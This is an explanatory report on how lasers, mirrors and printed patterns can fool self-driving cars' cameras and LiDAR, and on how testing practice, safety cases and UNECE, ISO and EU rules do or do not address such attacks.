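Random runs estimate the average failure rate over the sampled conditions, so they don't limit how often the car could fail against an attacker, who can choose the worst condition. Suppose the car fails only when a mirror stands at one particular position and tilt, a combination that comes up in one run out of 10,000. Then 3,000 random runs would have a 74% chance of missing it, in which case the engineer would report a failure rate below 0.1%. An attacker who found that position and tilt could make the car fail every time.

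To limit what an attacker can achieve, engineers need a reason to believe that untested conditions resemble tested ones. If they could show that moving a mirror by a centimetre never changes the car's stopping distance by more than 10 centimetres, testing every centimetre would cover the positions in between. Engineers can often work out such a limit for simple braking rules, but rarely a useful one for trained neural networks. A network's output can change abruptly, as when both detectors stopped detecting Cao and colleagues' cone after changes of 2 centimetres or less.

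## What do operators and regulators do about sensor attacks?

A car can check its camera against its LiDAR only if it has both. Regulators mostly leave the choice of sensors to the manufacturer, and ask for evidence that the finished car is safe.

### Waymo's sensors and Tesla's cameras

Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several kinds of sensor, as Weißenberg notes in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (2026), an article in a German engineering weekly. Waymo combines sensors because cameras supply visual detail and LiDAR supplies precise depth, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

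From 2014 Tesla's cars had a forward radar as a second kind of long-range sensor. At first the radar could only confirm what the camera had found and could not trigger emergency braking by itself. In 2016 Tesla gave it an equal role in detecting objects, a move towards the "either sensor" rule. Tesla began leaving the radar out of new cars in 2021, and announced the end of its short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Elon Musk argued that people drive with two eyes, so a car should be able to drive with cameras alone. Several experts have rejected the comparison, and former employees say Tesla's engineers warned him that a car without radar could crash if something obscured its cameras.

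A car without LiDAR is immune to false laser returns, but it has no independent distance measurement to check a printed pattern or a projected picture against. It can compare overlapping cameras or successive frames, and in October 2025 Tesla started adding a camera to the front bumper, which views the road from lower down. A convincing picture could still fool all of the cameras. Tesla's driving computer also contains two chips for redundancy, but both depend on the same cameras, so the second chip doesn't protect against a false image.

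Waymo's cars have the sensors to make the comparison that Tesla's can't, but they may not make it, because feature-level fusion, which Waymo seems to use, can hide conflicts between the sensors.

Crash statistics don't show which approach is safer against an attacker. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that crashes and near misses rose after Tesla removed the radar. If so, that is evidence about radar's value in ordinary traffic, where nobody is known to have been attacking the sensors. A robotaxi fleet could also drive millions of kilometres without a serious crash, yet its cars could still stop every time they encountered a $60 arrangement of mirrors. A sensor attack deliberately creates an unusual situation, and according to Weißenberg's article, cars using either approach do not reliably recognise such situations.

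### Waymo's generative simulator

Waymo describes simulation as one of three pillars of its safety work. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents a simulator that generates camera images and LiDAR data. The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. One simulation first follows a real event in which a vehicle drove the wrong way, then switches to generated images and LiDAR data as the simulated Waymo evades the vehicle.

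According to The Decoder, most companies train simulation models only on their own driving data, which limits the models to situations their cars have encountered. Genie 3 instead learned from a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to turn that knowledge into LiDAR data that matches Waymo's hardware.

Testing checks that compare camera and LiDAR data requires a simulator that produces both, but such a simulator can't necessarily simulate an attack. A model trained to generate a plausible street will presumably produce an image and a point cloud that agree, whereas a spoofing laser makes them disagree. Engineers would probably have to add the laser's effect themselves, as they do in CARLA.

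The Decoder also points out that Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, so outsiders can't judge from it how closely the generated LiDAR data match the real sensor's, let alone how a Waymo would respond to a false object. A company that tests its cars against lasers and mirrors has a good reason to keep the results private, since attackers could use them to learn what works. A lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that a company hasn't run the tests.

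### What test engineers find usable

*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports which open questions about testing matter most to practitioners at one carmaker. The paper does not name the company, though two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars. Four practitioners listed 12 questions, and five rated them for importance and urgency on a five-point scale. The top two, tied at 4.40, were how to test end-to-end systems, in which a neural network handles the whole task from sensor data to driving, and how to argue that this testing is complete. How to validate a simulator and manage the sim-to-real gap came next, at 4.20.

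The researchers then searched for papers on the two top questions, selected 17 from 1,389, and presented them to 21 practitioners. Most of the 17 generate dangerous traffic. Three alter what the camera records:

| Method | Practitioners' response |
|---|---|
| A printed pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt | Highly relevant, because they had seen similar failures |
| Edited images that disrupt lane detection | Novel and valuable, and useful for isolating the effect of one sensor in a fusion system |
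| Small changes to pixels throughout a video | Doubtful, because a real camera might never record such changes |

The T-shirt test appealed to them because they already knew of a similar fault, in which clothing of certain colours blended into the background and made the software miss pedestrians partly or completely. Choosing attacks that also expose accidental failures may therefore be a practical way to make attack tests part of a carmaker's routine. Mirror attacks would qualify, since glass and wet roads cause similar errors.

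None of the 17 papers manipulates LiDAR data, although the practitioners were interested in extending one image generator to point clouds. They also described obstacles that have little to do with attacks. Many of the company's test scenarios are recordings that engineers can't freely modify, and its infrastructure does not yet support large-scale simulation of arbitrary scenes. The search loop described earlier needs both modifiable scenarios and large-scale simulation. Several methods chained together so many tools that the practitioners doubted they could fit them into their existing software.

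The practitioners gave low priority to a method that searches for deadlocks among several self-driving cars, because they considered collisions more serious. They added that it could matter more with many vehicles, and the jams in San Francisco and Wuhan support this. A robotaxi company might therefore give the method higher priority.

### Does UN Regulation 155 cover a laser or a mirror?

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the main international rule on vehicle cyber security. Many countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle rules. The regulation requires a manufacturer to assess the risks to each new type of vehicle, protect against them, and test the protection before an authority approves the type for sale.

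The regulation defines cyber security as protection "from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". It does not mention LiDAR, cameras or altered objects on the road. An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, with a mitigation for each. Three of the entries resemble physical attacks on self-driving cars.

| Threat | Mitigation listed | Effect on a roadside attack |
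|---|---|---|
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | None, because a laser doesn't log in to anything |
| Manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access | Little, unless the attacker has to touch the car |
| Falsifying monitoring or driving data | Access control; comparing data from different sources "could" help | Useful, because this is a consistency check |

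The magnet is the closest parallel to a spoofing laser, because both feed a working sensor a false physical signal. But the mitigation is suited to hardware tampering, and the only entry that mentions cross-checking is about falsified data such as mileage.

A more important, general clause requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to be "exhaustive" and to cover "any other relevant risk" as well as the listed threats. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer has to find another. An authority could therefore insist that a manufacturer deal with laser spoofing, and must refuse approval if the assessment is inadequate. In practice, much depends on whether the assessor thinks of laser spoofing. Authorities check documents and test a sample of the protections, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer has rated as high.

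On a plain reading, the regulation covers laser attacks better than attacks that use a mirror or a printed board. A laser sends false signals into an electronic component. Because a mirror or a printed board changes the scene without interfering with the car's electronics, a manufacturer could argue that it is not a cyber threat.

After approval, UNECE also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles on the road for attacks, check whether their protections still work against newly discovered threats, and report at least once a year. A published attack on a LiDAR model that a manufacturer uses would seem to count as such a threat.

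### Three standards for one mirror

Engineers divide safety and security work among three standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as when a camera with no fault fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/SAE 21434 covers security against attackers.

Sensor attacks are hard to place in this division. A phantom car in the LiDAR data falls under ISO 21448 if a shop's glass front causes it, but under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker causes it with a mirror, though the sensor, the error and probably the remedy are the same. A safety team and a security team could each leave the problem to the other.

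The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, partly prevent this. They require effective communication between a manufacturer's safety and cyber security departments. Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and able to connect them with Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434.

### What the EU asks of a driverless car

For cyber threats, the EU rules refer manufacturers to Regulation 155, so it is equally unclear whether the rules cover attacks with mirrors and printed patterns. Other clauses could cover such attacks through their effects, because they require the manufacturer to analyse situations in which the car misunderstands its surroundings, whatever the cause, and to demonstrate "adequate robustness" of perception against malfunctioning sensor data.

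The rules give redundancy, and using different systems for the same job, as examples of possible safety measures, but they do not prescribe LiDAR or any particular combination of sensors. A manufacturer that relies on a second system must explain how the car switches to it, what checks are built in, and where the protection stops working. For a camera-LiDAR check, an accurate explanation would have to include attacks that fool both sensors.

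The minimum list of physical tests includes stationary cars, pedestrians, blocked lanes and vehicles that cut in, but no deliberate sensor attack. An authority can ask for additional scenarios. It also tests how the car responds to a fault in an individual unit by feeding in the signals a failed unit would produce. This is a better test for a dead sensor than for an attack that makes a working sensor report an object that isn't there.

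Some requirements concern false alarms. The car may not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. When it stops as a precaution, it should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², and the tests should confirm that it doesn't block the lane by stopping too often.

The car must also record the time and position of every collision, emergency manoeuvre and precautionary stop. These records could help expose attacks that leave no physical trace. For example, if ten cars brake hard at the same empty spot in an afternoon, someone should check the area for a mirror. An attack that hides a pedestrian would probably leave a record of the collision but not of its cause, because the car is not required to record raw sensor readings.

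Under the EU rules published on EUR-Lex, manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, particularly for scenes that are hard to stage on a track, but an authority can't approve a car on simulation alone. Manufacturers must show that the simulator's results match physical tests, justify their modelling assumptions, and state the limits within which the tool is valid. A company whose simulator omits reflections would therefore have to declare the omission.

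Until 2026, the EU allowed no more than 1,500 registrations a year of each type of driverless vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit first for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. If such a car relies on outside information, for example from sensors in a car park, that information must also be secure.

The EU's AI Act addresses deliberate deception more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks, and mentions inputs designed to make a model err. But as adopted in 2024, the Act exempts vehicles under EU type-approval law from most of its provisions, including this one. The Commission must instead take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules like those above.

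### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries with different systems, such as the United States.

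As of early December 2026, the UN Regulation on driverless vehicles is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. That is a longer wait than the month or so that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected for the rules.

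The United States and China are still working out their own versions. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), in January the American representative planned to publish the draft Global Technical Regulation for public comment. China's representative described a national rule that builds on the same draft with more detailed provisions. The UN text binds neither country until it becomes part of national law.

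The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety argument and monitoring of cars on the road than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their simulators must meet credibility criteria. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. That benchmark could be demanding for sensor attacks, because a human wouldn't notice an infrared laser and would drive on.

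Delegates are still discussing how much weight to give simulation, including whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the unresolved issues include credibility levels and safety margins, and a follow-up group will discuss safety arguments and end-to-end systems in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.

Proposed guidance on reporting cyber incidents has the same gap as Regulation 155. As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it would have manufacturers report any cyber security threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit (one of the car's onboard computers). A manufacturer could reasonably doubt that this includes a mirror placed beside the road to fool the car's sensors.

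### How attack tests enter a safety case

Both UN texts centre on a safety case. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, takes the same approach. The manufacturer breaks a broad claim of safety into narrower claims and provides evidence for each.

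Suppose a robotaxi company wants to argue that false LiDAR objects don't create an unreasonable risk. Its argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can't easily create a dense, car-shaped cluster of points | Laser tests on the exact LiDAR model in the car | A better laser, or a mirror |
| If one appears, the car notices that the camera disagrees | Detection and false-alarm rates, including against attackers who know about the check | An attack that fools both sensors |
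| The car then slows down without causing a crash | Closed-loop simulation and track tests | Close traffic behind, or many cars stopping at once |
| The simulator reproduces the attack accurately | The same attack run on a track and in simulation | Missing reflections or pulse timing |
| The company will find out about new attacks | Fleet records and a way for researchers to report problems | Records without sensor data |

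Sensor fusion mostly supports the second claim. Stating that the car has a camera and a LiDAR isn't enough, because the fused detectors that Cheng and colleagues attacked used both.

One realistic crash found by red-teaming in simulation is enough to refute the third claim, and the company then has to repair the car or narrow the claim, for instance to lower speeds. A search that finds no crash supports the claim, but much less strongly than a crash counts against it.

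Safety engineers usually multiply the chance of a fault by the chance that it causes harm. For attacks, the calculation would be

crashes per kilometre = attacks per kilometre × share the car misses × share of those that end in a crash

Suppose the car misses 10% of attacks and half of those cause a crash, so 5% of attacks end in a crash. With one attack every 10 million kilometres, the fleet has one such crash every 200 million kilometres. If instructions for a cheap attack spread and the rate rises to one attack every 100,000 kilometres, the fleet has one such crash every 2 million kilometres, even though the car handles attacks as well as before.

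Nobody has a reliable count of attacks, and past data wouldn't predict future numbers, because attackers respond to what works. But engineers can measure and improve the 5%, so a good safety case would report it separately instead of relying on attacks staying rare.

The evidence also goes out of date, since a red-team result for one version of the software may not hold for the next. Practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues gave a score of 3.80 out of 5 to the question of how to reuse safety evidence when a company keeps retraining its models and updating its cars remotely.
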